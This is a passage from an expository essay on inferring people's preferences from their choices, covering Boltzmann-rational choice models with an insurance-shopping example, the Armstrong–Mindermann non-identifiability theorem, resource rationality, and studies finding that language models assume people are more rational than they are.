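where β measures how reliably the person chooses what they value most. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. The model allows for mistakes, but it assumes that they are random and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

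Suppose that two insurers offer identical cover, one for $500 a year and the other for $540. Someone buys the dearer plan because it is at the top of a comparison website and the cheaper one is four pages down. Take β to be 0.05 per dollar. If the person cares only about price, the model gives the dearer plan a probability of 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%. If the person trusts the dearer insurer so much that its name is worth an extra $80 to them, the probability is 88%. An assistant that thought at first there was a 10% chance of such a taste should, by Bayes' rule, raise it to

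(0.1 × 0.88) / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.12) ≈ 45%

If the person makes the same choice three years in a row, the figure rises to 98%, and the assistant will recommend the more expensive plan. If the assistant had ruled out a preference for the insurer from the start, it would have to lower β and conclude that the person hardly responds to prices.

A model that includes search costs applies the same formula to the decision to stop looking. Suppose the person thinks an hour's search has a one in four chance of finding the same cover for $40 less, and would pay $25 to avoid the hour. Searching saves $10 on average, so stopping is better by $15, and someone who cares only about price stops 68% of the time. Including the times they search and still choose the more expensive plan, they buy it 72% of the time. Someone with a taste for the more expensive insurer buys it 97% of the time. One purchase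 now raises the assistant's estimate that the person has this taste only from 10% to 13%, and three purchases raise it to 22%. This assistant will look for the cheaper plan, since searching takes it almost no effort.

In this example it hardly matters whether stopping was a mistake or a sensible use of time, because the person would welcome the cheaper plan either way. The distinction matters more when a person refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $14. The assistant should respect the refusal if the person dislikes losses, but if they failed to work out that the bet is worth $2 on average, it should tell them. Oprea and Bernheim drew different conclusions from their experiments about how often each explanation applies.

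Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an assistant cannot settle such questions by observation alone, even if it watches for longer and sees, for example, whether the person buys the cheaper plan when both are on the same page. They split a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Behaviour reveals only the combination, p(R), and for any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from that R.

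Suppose that an assistant knows everything this person would do in any situation. These explanations all predict the behaviour perfectly:

- The person wants cheap cover and stops searching when it becomes tiresome.
- The person wants nothing, and simply has the habit of behaving this way.
- The person wants to perform exactly these actions, and performs them without error.
- The person wants expensive cover, and has a planner that works against whatever they want.

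The usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation that fits does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. The explanations that rely on habit or on wanting the actions themselves need little more than a description of the behaviour. The sensible explanation also has to separate the person's wants from their biases, so it is probably longer. The explanation that reverses the person's wants is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is almost the same length. These comparisons hold only for programming languages that Armstrong and Mindermann call "reasonable".

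People reject the idea that shoppers want the opposite of what they buy because of assumptions they bring to the evidence, such as that someone who sees two identical plans side by side will pick the one they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They note that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so people must share many such assumptions.

When several explanations remain plausible, the choice of assumption has consequences. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studied how people decide which of two patients should get a kidney. Earlier interviews had found that some people consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. Others count the features in each patient's favour. A standard model that adds a fixed amount for each dependent will misdescribe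 both groups. The paper's models first learn how a person simplifies each feature and then combine the results. They predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models.

Learning which rule someone uses does not show why they use it. One person may ignore the number of dependents to save effort, and would want a program to consider it. Another may believe that a parent of one child and a parent of four have an equal claim to a kidney. Both make the same choices, but a program that counted the children would help the first person and overrule the second.

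### Assuming that people use their resources well

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose resource rationality as the missing assumption. A program could instead be given a list of known biases, but its inferences will go wrong if the list is incomplete. It could also learn people's biases and preferences together, but that approach is subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Resource rationality restricts the possible planners to those that make good use of limited time and memory. It excludes a planner that works against the person's own wants, and it gives more weight to choices people made after long thought than to hasty ones. The proposal is consistent with the theorem, because assuming that people are trying to do well is itself a normative assumption.

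Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea but thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. That objection applies to explanations that treat biases as adaptations to our ancestors' surroundings, but it has less force against a model that counts only the time and effort a choice takes today.

As with the anchoring model, the researcher still has to choose the cost of thinking, and the inferred preference depends on that choice. In the insurance example, the assistant's conclusion relied on guesses that an hour was worth $25 and that the person expected little from searching.

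Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, showed that a program can estimate one such limit from behaviour. Their simulated user sees an object in a room and must remember it to choose the correct end of a T-shaped maze. The user's memory decays, but the user acts as well as possible on what it remembers. The program recovered the rate of decay from fewer than 100 steps, which could help it decide whether to remind the user or tell them where to go. But the researchers gave the program the layout of the maze, the user's goal and the kind of memory failure, so it had to find only the rate of decay. They tested the method on simulated users whose behaviour followed the model exactly, and real people's behaviour may not.

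Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that most resource-rational models still describe preferences with a single utility function. Someone undecided between two values, as people may be in the disease problem, has no single function for these models to recover. The base-rate errors in Nairobi suggest that not all errors save effort.

### What language models assume about people

Language models already interpret people's choices without anyone specifying a planner for them. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on the large set of gambles that Peterson and colleagues used. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which gamble a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher average payout. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with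 that rule and at 0.61 with the model's predictions. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave less rational answers that were closer to people's actual choices.

The researchers also tested inverse modelling. In an earlier experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, people saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Choosing one sweet over two others, for example, suggests a stronger liking than choosing it over nothing. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with that of a model that assumes choosers are rational apart from random error. People therefore interpret others' choices as more rational than those choices tend to be, and GPT-4o does the same.

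A program that interprets people's choices as they expect will not predict those choices accurately, which creates a problem for developers. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models for the two purposes. A model that simulates people should keep the shortcuts that sacrifice quality to save effort, and one that meets people's expectations should drop them.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments on business decisions. On average, the models' stock orders and sales forecasts were closer to the best possible ones than people's were. In the forecasting experiment, the researchers described each forecaster by a number α in the rule

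new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest sales − old forecast)

In a stable market each change is noise, so the best α is 0, while in an unstable market it is 0.94. People's α was 0.59 in the stable market and 0.89 in the unstable one. Every model reacted less than people did, which brought it closer to the ideal in the stable market but further from it in the unstable one. Models can therefore be more rational than people on average simply because they tend to react less.

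*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes that human choices consist of a classically rational part plus a correction, and that language models calculate only the rational part. If so, the models can stand in for people only where the correction is small. The forecasting result does not fit this proposal neatly, because the models also departed from the ideal.

In both of Liu's tasks the chooser could see every option, so neither shows how a model interprets the choice of someone who stopped searching early. Researchers could test this with the insurance purchase by telling a model that the cheaper plan was four pages down, then moving it to the first page, and seeing whether the model's estimate of the buyer's preference for the more expensive insurer changes.
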